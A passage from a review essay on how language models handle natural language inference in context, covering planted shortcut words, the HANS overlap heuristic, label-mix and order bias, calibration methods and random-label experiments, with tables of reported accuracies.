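| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 | 29.5 |
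| OPT-13B | 18.9 | 32.9 |

When the shortcut is a word, the largest model differs clearly from the other three, which show no trend with size. When it is a sentence, size makes little difference on average, and on product reviews the largest model's score falls less than the smallest's, by 34.6 points compared with 49.8. Tang and colleagues say that the trend of larger models losing more also holds when models extract information. But when OPT models extracted directors' names, a planted word lowered the smallest model's score by 15.6 points and the largest model's by 6.6.

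They also compare two GPT-2 models, and the trigger word barely affects the smaller one. That model scored about 50% on the two-label tasks even without the trigger, which is chance, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose from a mild trigger.

Song and colleagues repeat the claim about size and offer an explanation from earlier work, that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from a prompt, including misleading ones. The explanation is sensible, but it implies that a larger model will also be better at learning the intended rule, so whether it learns that rule or a shortcut should depend on what the examples support.

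A second experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this. They inserted the meaningless token "cf" into eight of the 16 film reviews in the prompt and labelled those eight positive. In one version they drew the 16 reviews at random, so about half of the eight were positive anyway. GPT-4 then classified 11% of the test reviews containing the token as positive, and GPT-3.5 classified 17% as positive. In another version all 16 reviews were negative, and only the eight with the token were labelled positive. The figures were then 89% for GPT-4 and 30% for GPT-3.5.

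In the second version, only the token explained the labels, so a model that learns well from examples ought to use it. Relying on the token is a security problem if an attacker can write the examples, but it isn't quite the same failing as choosing a surface rule when the intended rule fits equally well. On the HANS constructions, where both rules fit, GPT-4 was usually the harder of the two models to mislead.

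### Demonstrations that resemble the test pair

In the HANS tests of Megatron-Turing, the effect of adding examples depended on whether they could closely resemble the question. For the main results, the model's developers removed any example with the same construction as the test pair, and most versions of the model then got worse with more than two examples. When the developers left those examples in, accuracy rose substantially as they added more examples.

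The developers took this as early evidence that prompting doesn't automatically avoid overfitting to narrow data. HANS has 30 constructions in equal numbers, so a prompt with 32 random demonstrations would include the test pair's exact construction about two thirds of the time.

The gain may have little to do with grammar, though. Each of the 30 constructions has only one label, so a demonstration with the same construction always has the right answer. A model can raise its HANS score by copying the label of the most similar example, which is also a shortcut. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing entailed and non-entailed versions of a construction together.

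Another way to test for copying is to include a demonstration that is nearly identical to the question but has a different label. Wang and colleagues did this with SNLI pairs in which people had changed a few words of the premise or hypothesis so that the label changed. If the models copied the label of the most similar example, their accuracy would fall sharply. With the nearly identical example as the only demonstration, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 74% to 90% when the premise differed, and from 75% to 88% when the hypothesis did. GPT-4's accuracy stayed at about 90%. Adding the example after 16 random demonstrations did not lower either model's accuracy.

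So neither model copied labels blindly. Part of GPT-3.5's gain could come from avoiding the near-twin's label, which is always wrong for the test pair, and so choosing between two options instead of three. But the model would have to infer that pattern from a single example, so the contrast more likely helped it focus on the words that determine the label.

### Swapping MNLI examples for HANS examples

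The experiments described so far used examples chosen to create a pattern. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) asked whether ordinary demonstrations do any harm. They compared fine-tuned RoBERTa models with four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned Alpaca versions. The tasks were NLI, paraphrase identification and question answering. Each task had a standard dataset and one or more adversarial datasets designed to make the usual shortcuts fail. For NLI, the standard dataset was MNLI and the adversarial ones were HANS and ANLI.

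They first adapted every model on the standard data, through fine-tuning or through demonstrations, and tested it on both types of dataset. To compare the scores they fitted a line through the origin:

adversarial score = β × standard score

A β of 1 means that a model does equally well on standard and adversarial datasets, after adjustment for chance. The prompted models came closer to 1 than the fine-tuned ones, and Alpaca came slightly closer than LLaMA. But adversarial datasets may just be harder, so this comparison can't show what causes a gap in performance.

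To address that, they ran a second comparison that kept the adversarial test fixed and changed only the adaptation data, from standard to adversarial. In NLI, for example, the prompted models answered HANS questions after either MNLI or HANS demonstrations. If the MNLI examples had taught the overlap heuristic, replacing them with HANS examples should have removed it and raised the score. The prompted models' scores hardly changed, while RoBERTa scored much higher after training that included adversarial data.

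In a separate analysis of variance, which divides the variation in scores among its possible causes, the type of demonstration also had little effect on the prompted models' scores. It accounted for about 0.03% of the total variation (p = 0.72), while model size accounted for about 20%.

Weber and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations are only a minor problem for prompted models. The result suggests that random MNLI demonstrations didn't teach LLaMA or Alpaca much of a shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about whether these models are robust. A model would also score the same with either set of demonstrations if it got the overlap heuristic from pretraining and ignored the demonstrations, or if it guessed. The analysis of variance also pools three tasks, so a gain on one could cancel a loss on another.

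The comparison with RoBERTa is uneven, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge. Each prompt contained about five demonstrations, while RoBERTa was fine-tuned on thousands of examples, so it had far more opportunity to learn from adversarial data.

The source of the demonstrations can affect a prompted model's answers. In Yuan and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected far more of the false hypotheses in HANS when its demonstrations also came from HANS instead of MNLI. The MNLI examples may have made the model more likely to answer "entailment", the HANS examples may have corrected a habit it already had, or some HANS examples may have been similar enough to the test pair for the model to copy their answers.

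### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in how well the surface rule fits the demonstrations explain most of the conflict. The rule fits all 16 demonstrations in Si and colleagues' prompts, but in a random sample of MNLI it usually fails on nearly every entailed example.

Complete overlap is so rare in MNLI that a prompt with eight random entailed examples would contain only 0.13 such pairs on average. The rule "1 means complete overlap" would assign 0 to almost all the entailments and so mislabel about half of the examples in the prompt. A random prompt would be ambiguous in Si and colleagues' sense only if all eight entailed examples had complete overlap, which practically never happens.

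Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the difference. For a learner that is choosing between the two rules after a set of demonstrations D:

P(overlap | D) / P(entailment | D) = [P(overlap) / P(entailment)] × [P(D | overlap) / P(D | entailment)]

The first fraction on the right is the learner's preference before it sees the examples, and the second compares how well each rule accounts for their labels. With ambiguous examples the second fraction is 1, so the learner's preference doesn't change. With random MNLI examples it is close to 0, so even a learner that favours overlap should drop the strict rule. Language models don't follow this formula exactly. For example, text-davinci-002 still predicted entailment on about half of the overlap pairs even after examples that contradicted the overlap rule. But the formula does explain why a planted correlation is a much harsher test than a natural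 one.

MNLI contains weaker tendencies, such as more frequent negation in contradictions, and a prompt of randomly chosen examples preserves them. But five or even 16 examples give a model little evidence of these tendencies, much less than fine-tuning on the whole dataset does.

The prompts also differed in whether they stated the task. Si and colleagues' basic prompt had bare labels and no instruction, so only the examples showed what the task was. Weber and colleagues framed every pair as a question about entailment. Text-davinci-002's results suggest that naming the task matters a lot for a tuned model, and less for a base model like LLaMA.

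The HANS demonstrations in Weber and colleagues' second comparison come from 30 constructions. Five random demonstrations would include the test pair's own construction only about 16% of the time, so the prompts rarely included the kind of example that helped Megatron-Turing most.

The risk is greater with demonstrations that someone writes or selects than with random ones. A person who needs a few quick entailments may produce all of them by shortening the premise, as the SNLI workers often did, and write the non-entailments from scratch. This accidentally makes the prompt ambiguous between the intended task and a shortcut. The prompted models in these experiments all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at working out the intended task.

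### Training a model to ignore a named feature

Instructions to use entailment did little for davinci and only so much for text-davinci-002. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, trained models to obey such instructions, a method that they call Focus Instruction Tuning. Each training example comes with an instruction to focus on a feature, to ignore one, or both. The correct answer then depends on the instruction:

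- If the instruction is to focus on the real task, or to ignore the surface feature, the target is the true label.
- If the instruction is to focus on the surface feature, the target is the label that the experimenters have assigned to that feature.

Their NLI test used MNLI's genre as the surface feature, pairing government texts with contradiction, fiction with neutral and travel guides with entailment. For a travel pair whose true label is contradiction, the model should answer "contradiction" when told to ignore genre and "entailment" when told to focus on it. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, on 7,200 pairs in which genre and true label were unrelated. In some test sets genre agreed with the label 90% of the time, in others 10%, and in others the associations were swapped.

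The tuned models followed both kinds of instruction well and did much better than the same models with four demonstrations. When told to ignore genre, they also scored above 80% on three genres that were not in the training data. They inevitably did badly when told to focus on a new genre, because the training data did not show which label went with it.

Focus tuning may be little better than balanced training data at removing a shortcut, though. Lamb and colleagues' parallel experiment on sentiment, with "Pineapple" and "Bayesian" as the planted words, includes ordinary fine-tuning on the true labels. When told to ignore the planted word, Llama 3.1 averaged 95.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 95.0% after focus tuning. Focus tuning adds the ability to switch between rules. When told to use the planted word, the model averaged 99.8% after focus tuning, compared with 44.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

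Spurious correlations in training data have uneven effects. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant features in 10% or 90% of the training examples for Llama models. The higher share often lowered accuracy but sometimes left it unchanged or raised it.

Lamb and colleagues also tried focus tuning on HANS and report that overlapping heuristics caused difficulties. This is understandable, since the heuristics are nested. A subsequence always consists of shared words, so a model can't easily focus on subsequences while ignoring shared words. Genre, by contrast, is easy to name and separate from entailment.

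## The mix and order of labels in the prompt

Demonstrations can also push a model towards one answer even when no surface feature is associated with either label. A model with majority-label bias tends to favour the label that appears most often in the prompt, so if twelve of sixteen demonstrations are entailments, it may answer "entailment" more often. A model with recency bias tends to favour the labels of the last few demonstrations. Both are forms of label bias, and the prompt writer can cause them without noticing.

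Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, described the effects of both the mix and the order of labels while studying why GPT-3's accuracy varied so much between prompts. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version four film reviews as demonstrations. The last label had more influence than the majority label. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although only half were. With two demonstrations, swapping their order changed accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Adding a single demonstration to an empty prompt often lowered accuracy, because the model tended to repeat that example's label.

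Zhao and colleagues also found a common-token bias, a bias towards answers that are frequent in the pretraining text. On a dataset with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This bias doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so balancing the labels in the prompt won't remove it.

### How a leaning changes a HANS score

Suppose a model gives two entailed HANS pairs entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and two non-entailed pairs 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks the pairs perfectly, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it gets one wrong. Now suppose that a different mix or order of labels multiplies the odds of "entailment" by the same factor for every pair. The model's reading of the sentences stays the same, but its score changes:

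| Odds of "entailment" multiplied by | Entailed pairs right | Non-entailed pairs right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 75% |
| 1/2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| 1/5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 75% |

The pattern in the top row looks like the overlap heuristic, but a prompt that ends with several entailment examples could also produce it. Ending the prompt with several non-entailment examples instead could make the same model look resistant to the heuristic.

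Averaging the two accuracies doesn't fully correct for this, because a leaning toward one label can raise or lower the average for any model with some ability to tell the pairs apart. A measure that uses only the ranking, such as the area under a precision-recall curve, would be the same in all four rows.

### Which way Megatron-Turing leaned

Smith and colleagues saw these effects when they tested Megatron-Turing on HANS. Two demonstrations weakened the model's strong initial preference for one of the two answers, but its answers still depended heavily on the label mix. The model was much less likely to answer "non-entailment" when the share of non-entailed demonstrations was small, and this likelihood rose quickly as the share grew. Label order also affected accuracy, which was highest when the two labels alternated or came in random order.

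Smith and colleagues then used the label mix to counter the model's own bias. With two demonstrations, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73% when both were entailed examples (labelled "negative" in the paper, where "positive" means non-entailment). These would have pushed the model towards "entailment". Since half of the test pairs are entailments and accuracy went up, the model had probably been rejecting too many hypotheses with the usual two demonstrations.

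This leaning is the opposite of BERT's, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the model's inherent biases at first made it very susceptible to the three heuristics. The leaning may have reversed between prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with two. Separate accuracies for the two labels under each prompt would show whether it did.

The model scored highest, at 78.6%, with more demonstrations and a shifted cutoff, where an answer needs a higher or lower probability than usual to count as "entailment". The same model can score 70% or 79% without any change to its weights. Shifting the cutoff adds no information about the sentences, so at least some of that difference comes from correcting a bias toward one label.

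### Contextual calibration

Smith and colleagues corrected the bias by shifting the model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues had proposed a more general method, contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations. The experimenter keeps the demonstrations but replaces the test item with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then assign all labels equal probability. Given one prompt with a negative and a positive film review, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive.

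The method divides each label's probability for the test item, p(l), by its probability for the content-free input, c(l), and rescales the results to add up to 1:

q(l) = [p(l) / c(l)] / Σₖ [p(k) / c(k)]

Zhao and colleagues write the division as multiplication by a matrix, diag(c)⁻¹, and choose the label with the highest result. They average c over three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker that stands for a masked word. Here is an invented NLI example:

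| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free input, c | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Test pair, p | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| p / c | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Calibrated, q | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

Before calibration, the model answers "entailment" for this pair, with a probability of 0.5. But it gives entailment 0.6 when it has no real pair to classify, so this pair lowered the probability of entailment. After calibration, the answer is "neutral".

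Contradiction rises from 0.10 to 0.32 even though the pair contains no evidence for it. Dividing by a small number magnifies errors, so the method can be badly wrong about a label to which the model gives a very low probability on the content-free input.

Zhao and colleagues tested calibration on two entailment datasets, RTE and CommitmentBank (CB). CB has three labels and only 56 test pairs. The table shows the percentage accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. For prompts with demonstrations, the figure is an average over five sets of demonstrations.

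| Demonstrations | CB, before | CB, after | RTE, before | RTE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4 | 48.2 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| 1 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| 4 | 45.2 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| 8 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

Calibration helped a lot on CB but hardly at all on RTE. About half of the CB test pairs are contradictions, so always giving that answer would score about 50%, and some of the gains only brought the model up to that level. Calibration also made the results steadier. With four demonstrations, the standard deviation across the five sets fell from 19.4 to 6.7 points on CB. Zhao and colleagues hadn't balanced the labels in the demonstrations, so some of the original spread probably came from the label mix.

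### Why "N/A" is a poor test item for NLI

If "N/A" fills both the premise and hypothesis slots of an NLI prompt, the two texts are identical. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that a model may then answer "entailment" because the texts match. That is arguably the right answer, since any statement entails itself. Either way, the complete overlap means that the input isn't content-free. A model that uses the overlap heuristic will seem to lean towards entailment in general, and calibration will penalise entailment on every pair, including those with little overlap.

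(Zhou and colleagues report that on QNLI, a dataset of questions and possible answers, the calibrated model still leaned towards entailment. An inflated estimate should have pushed it the other way, so this may not be the only thing wrong with the method there.)

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes using random words from the test set as the content-free input instead. This avoids exact repetition and reflects the task's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model can still find accidental relations between two random strings.

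Their own method, batch calibration, uses real test items without their labels. It averages the model's scores for each label over a batch and subtracts that average from the score for each item:

answer(x) = the label l with the highest s(l | x) − mean of s(l) over the batch

Here s is the log-probability of the label, so subtracting is equivalent to dividing probabilities. Around ten unlabelled items were enough for good results.

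The next table gives accuracy in per cent for a smaller and a larger version of Google's PaLM 2, with one demonstration per label. The ANLI scores are averages over its three rounds.

| Model and dataset | No calibration | "N/A" | Random words | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MNLI | 68.5 | 60.1 | 63.5 | 75.1 |
| Smaller, ANLI | 43.1 | 39.9 | 40.8 | 55.2 |
| Smaller, CB | 45.7 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 78.2 |
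| Smaller, RTE | 80.9 | 79.8 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Larger, MNLI | 72.8 | 79.5 | 71.5 | 81.3 |
| Larger, ANLI | 60.9 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Larger, CB | 92.9 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| Larger, RTE | 75.1 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 85.4 |

Calibration with "N/A" lowered the smaller model's accuracy on all four datasets but raised the larger model's on three. Batch calibration gave the highest accuracy in every case. Its gains suggest that label bias caused a good part of both models' errors, even though the labels in the prompt were balanced. Balancing the labels evidently doesn't remove the effects of their order, the words used for them or pretraining.

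Batch calibration assumes that the labels should receive similar average scores. This assumption suits MNLI and HANS, whose labels are balanced. But the method lowered the larger model's accuracy by about three points on each of two paraphrase datasets, where one label is more common.

### A bias that depends on overlap

All these methods apply one correction per label to every pair, so they can't repair a bias that appears only when overlap is high. For example, a model might be unbiased on ordinary pairs but multiply the odds of "entailment" by six when the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. If the experimenter estimates the bias from a content-free input without overlap, the correction changes nothing, and the model fails on HANS as before. If the experimenter estimates it from HANS, the correction divides the odds by six for every pair. Accuracy on HANS improves, but an ordinary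 entailed pair with odds of three to one in favour of entailment now has odds of one to two, so the model rejects it.

Batch calibration on HANS alone can hide the overlap heuristic. Every pair in the batch has complete overlap, so the average includes the effect of the heuristic as well as any general label bias, and the method subtracts both. A higher HANS score after calibration therefore doesn't establish that label bias caused the original errors. An experimenter can test this by estimating the correction on low-overlap pairs and then applying it to HANS. If the model still predicts entailment too often, general label bias can't be the reason.

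Megatron-Turing's results after its correction show the same limit. With 32 demonstrations and shifted predictions, the model got 75% of the entailed HANS pairs and 76% of the others right, averaged over all constructions, so it had almost no overall leaning toward either label. Half of the pairs for each heuristic are entailments, but the model answered "entailment" to 33% of the lexical overlap pairs, 62% of the subsequence pairs and 53% of the constituent pairs. A higher cutoff for "entailment" would reduce the false acceptances in the subsequence group but make the model reject even more of the valid overlap pairs, so no single cutoff suits both groups.

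### Whether the labels have to be right

If a model responds to how often and how recently a label appears, it may not matter much whether each label is correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the labels of 16 demonstrations with random ones. They used six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, and two ways of computing the answer. One picks the label that is most probable given the input, and the other, the channel method, picks the label that makes the input most probable. Averaged over datasets, random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points for classification tasks.

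Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer. In their view, the model has already learned how inputs relate to labels during pretraining. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points.

This seems to conflict with the experiments on planted shortcuts, where the model could learn only from the pairing of inputs with labels. The choice of label words may explain some of the difference. When the labels are "true" and "false", a model can rely on what it knows about those words, which it can't do with the 1 and 0 that Si and colleagues used.

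The averages are also weak evidence about NLI. Only five of the 26 datasets are NLI datasets, and Min and colleagues note that some of the models scored no better than guessing on many tasks when they predicted the label directly. If a model can't do a task with correct labels, wrong labels won't lower its accuracy.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) is a reply that reports each dataset separately. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every percentage point of labels that the researchers made wrong. They also compared random labels with shuffled ones. Shuffling the existing labels among the demonstrations breaks most of the correct pairings but keeps the label mix, while random labels change the mix as well. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) on three NLI datasets. SICK has three labels,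 and its sentences are mostly about everyday scenes.

| Model and dataset | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Shuffled | Random | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CB | 17.9 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 20.7 | 13.2 |
| GPT-NeoX, CB | 8.9 | 60.4 | 49.3 | 30.0 | 21.1 |
| GPT-J, SICK | 30.5 | 57.9 | 42.8 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, SICK | 56.6 | 65.6 | 50.3 | 47.3 | 33.0 |
| GPT-J, RTE | 52.7 | 53.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 44.6 |
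| GPT-NeoX, RTE | 52.7 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 55.9 | 54.8 |

On CB, GPT-J lost only 2 points when the labels were shuffled but 32 when they were random. Neutral pairs are rare in CB, while random labelling makes about a third of the demonstrations neutral, so GPT-J probably answered "neutral" far too often. Shuffling also leaves somewhat more labels correct by chance, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. GPT-J's 52.9% with correct labels is only slightly above the score for always answering "contradiction", so it seems to have learned little from the demonstrations except which labels are common.

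GPT-NeoX lost 11 points on CB from shuffling, so it made some use of the pairing. On SICK, each model lost about 15 points from shuffling, although results varied a lot between sets of demonstrations. On RTE, neither model did much better than always giving one answer, so the small effect of wrong labels there doesn't mean the models are robust.

Min and colleagues found a similar effect of the label mix. Random labels lowered GPT-J's performance with the channel method by 5.0 points, but by only 3.5 points when the labels were drawn in proportion to how common each one really is. Part of the apparent effect of wrong labels therefore came from the mix.

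Making every label wrong is a stricter test, which in a two-label task such as RTE means swapping the labels. A model that learned the swapped rule would score well below 50%, while one that ignored it would score the same as before. GPT-J's 44.6% and GPT-NeoX's 54.8% are too close to chance to distinguish the two cases. Weber and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues in which models learned nonsensical links between inputs and labels under certain conditions. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, sensitivity to wrong labels generally rose with model size up to GPT-J and then levelled off, even at GPT-3's 175 billion weights.

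### 1,536 ways to set up a prompt

The label mix had only a small effect in a second experiment by Weber and colleagues, the researchers who had compared MNLI and HANS demonstrations. They tested the same LLaMA and Alpaca models on 600 pairs from ANLI and varied everything at once:

- the model's size and whether it was instruction-tuned
- the wording of the instruction
- two or five demonstrations, from ANLI or from a paraphrase task
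- labels that were balanced, random or all the same
- calibration with a content-free input, or none
- the same or different instruction wordings for the demonstrations and the question

Combining the options gave 1,536 setups. The large models' accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%. Weber and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each factor changed accuracy on average across all the other choices.

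The wording of the instruction mattered most, and instruction tuning also helped consistently. Balancing the labels instead of drawing the demonstrations at random brought a small gain that wasn't statistically significant, as did using five demonstrations instead of two. Giving all demonstrations the same label reliably lowered the accuracy of large models.

This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to, because balanced and random labels differ very little in such short prompts. If the three labels are equally common, five random demonstrations will all have the same label in only one of 81 prompts. With two demonstrations, even a "balanced" prompt must omit one of the three labels. When Weber and colleagues made the mix extreme, accuracy did fall, as majority-label bias would predict.

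They also measured accuracy, while Smith and colleagues looked at the model's predicted probabilities as well. Changing the mix of labels can shift many answers without changing accuracy much, especially on a dataset as hard as ANLI. Whether the shift helps depends on which label the model was already biased toward. Two entailed demonstrations helped Megatron-Turing because they countered its bias. Such gains and losses partly cancel out in an average over many models and prompts.

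The comparison also favoured instruction wording. Weber and colleagues first tried 15 wordings on ANLI and then compared the two best with the two worst, so they were almost certain to find a large difference. The size of the effect shows how much a bad choice can matter, but choosing between two sensible wordings would usually matter less. Still, some wordings with similarly high accuracy led to very different predictions. One possible reason is that each wording creates its own bias towards a label, in which case some of the effect of the instruction is label bias too.

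Calibration lowered average accuracy for every model size except the smallest, which has 7 billion weights. Its effect also depended on other choices more than any other factor's did, with eight statistically significant interactions. Some of the smallest model's best results came from combining calibration with particular instructions and demonstrations from the paraphrase task. The average drop in accuracy fits Zhou and colleagues' warning about content-free inputs for sentence pairs. The pattern across sizes differs from their results, in which calibrating with "N/A" helped the larger PaLM 2 on ANLI and hurt the smaller one. This kind of calibration is therefore hard to recommend for NLI unless someone has checked it on the model and prompt being used.

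### Newer uses of calibration

These experiments all used models from 2023 or earlier. Calibration is harder to apply to many current models because it needs a probability for each label. If a model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may already determine the label, and some providers don't release probabilities.

According to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), contextual calibration uses only the first token of a label, so it misses biases that arise when labels differ in length, as "entailment" and "not entailment" do. The paper proposes calibrating the whole label instead. *Beyond Performance* (2024) considers fine-tuning on a few labelled examples as an alternative to calibration. For NLI, this would change the model's weights and could teach it a shortcut, since RoBERTa learned the overlap heuristic from as few as 16 MNLI examples per label.

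*TriCalRAG* (2026), a study of how well language models diagnose computer faults, uses contextual and batch calibration to investigate why a model's answers are lopsided. If correcting for label bias evens out the answers, a general leaning toward some labels may be enough to explain the imbalance. The same approach would work for a current model on HANS if the correction came from pairs with low overlap.
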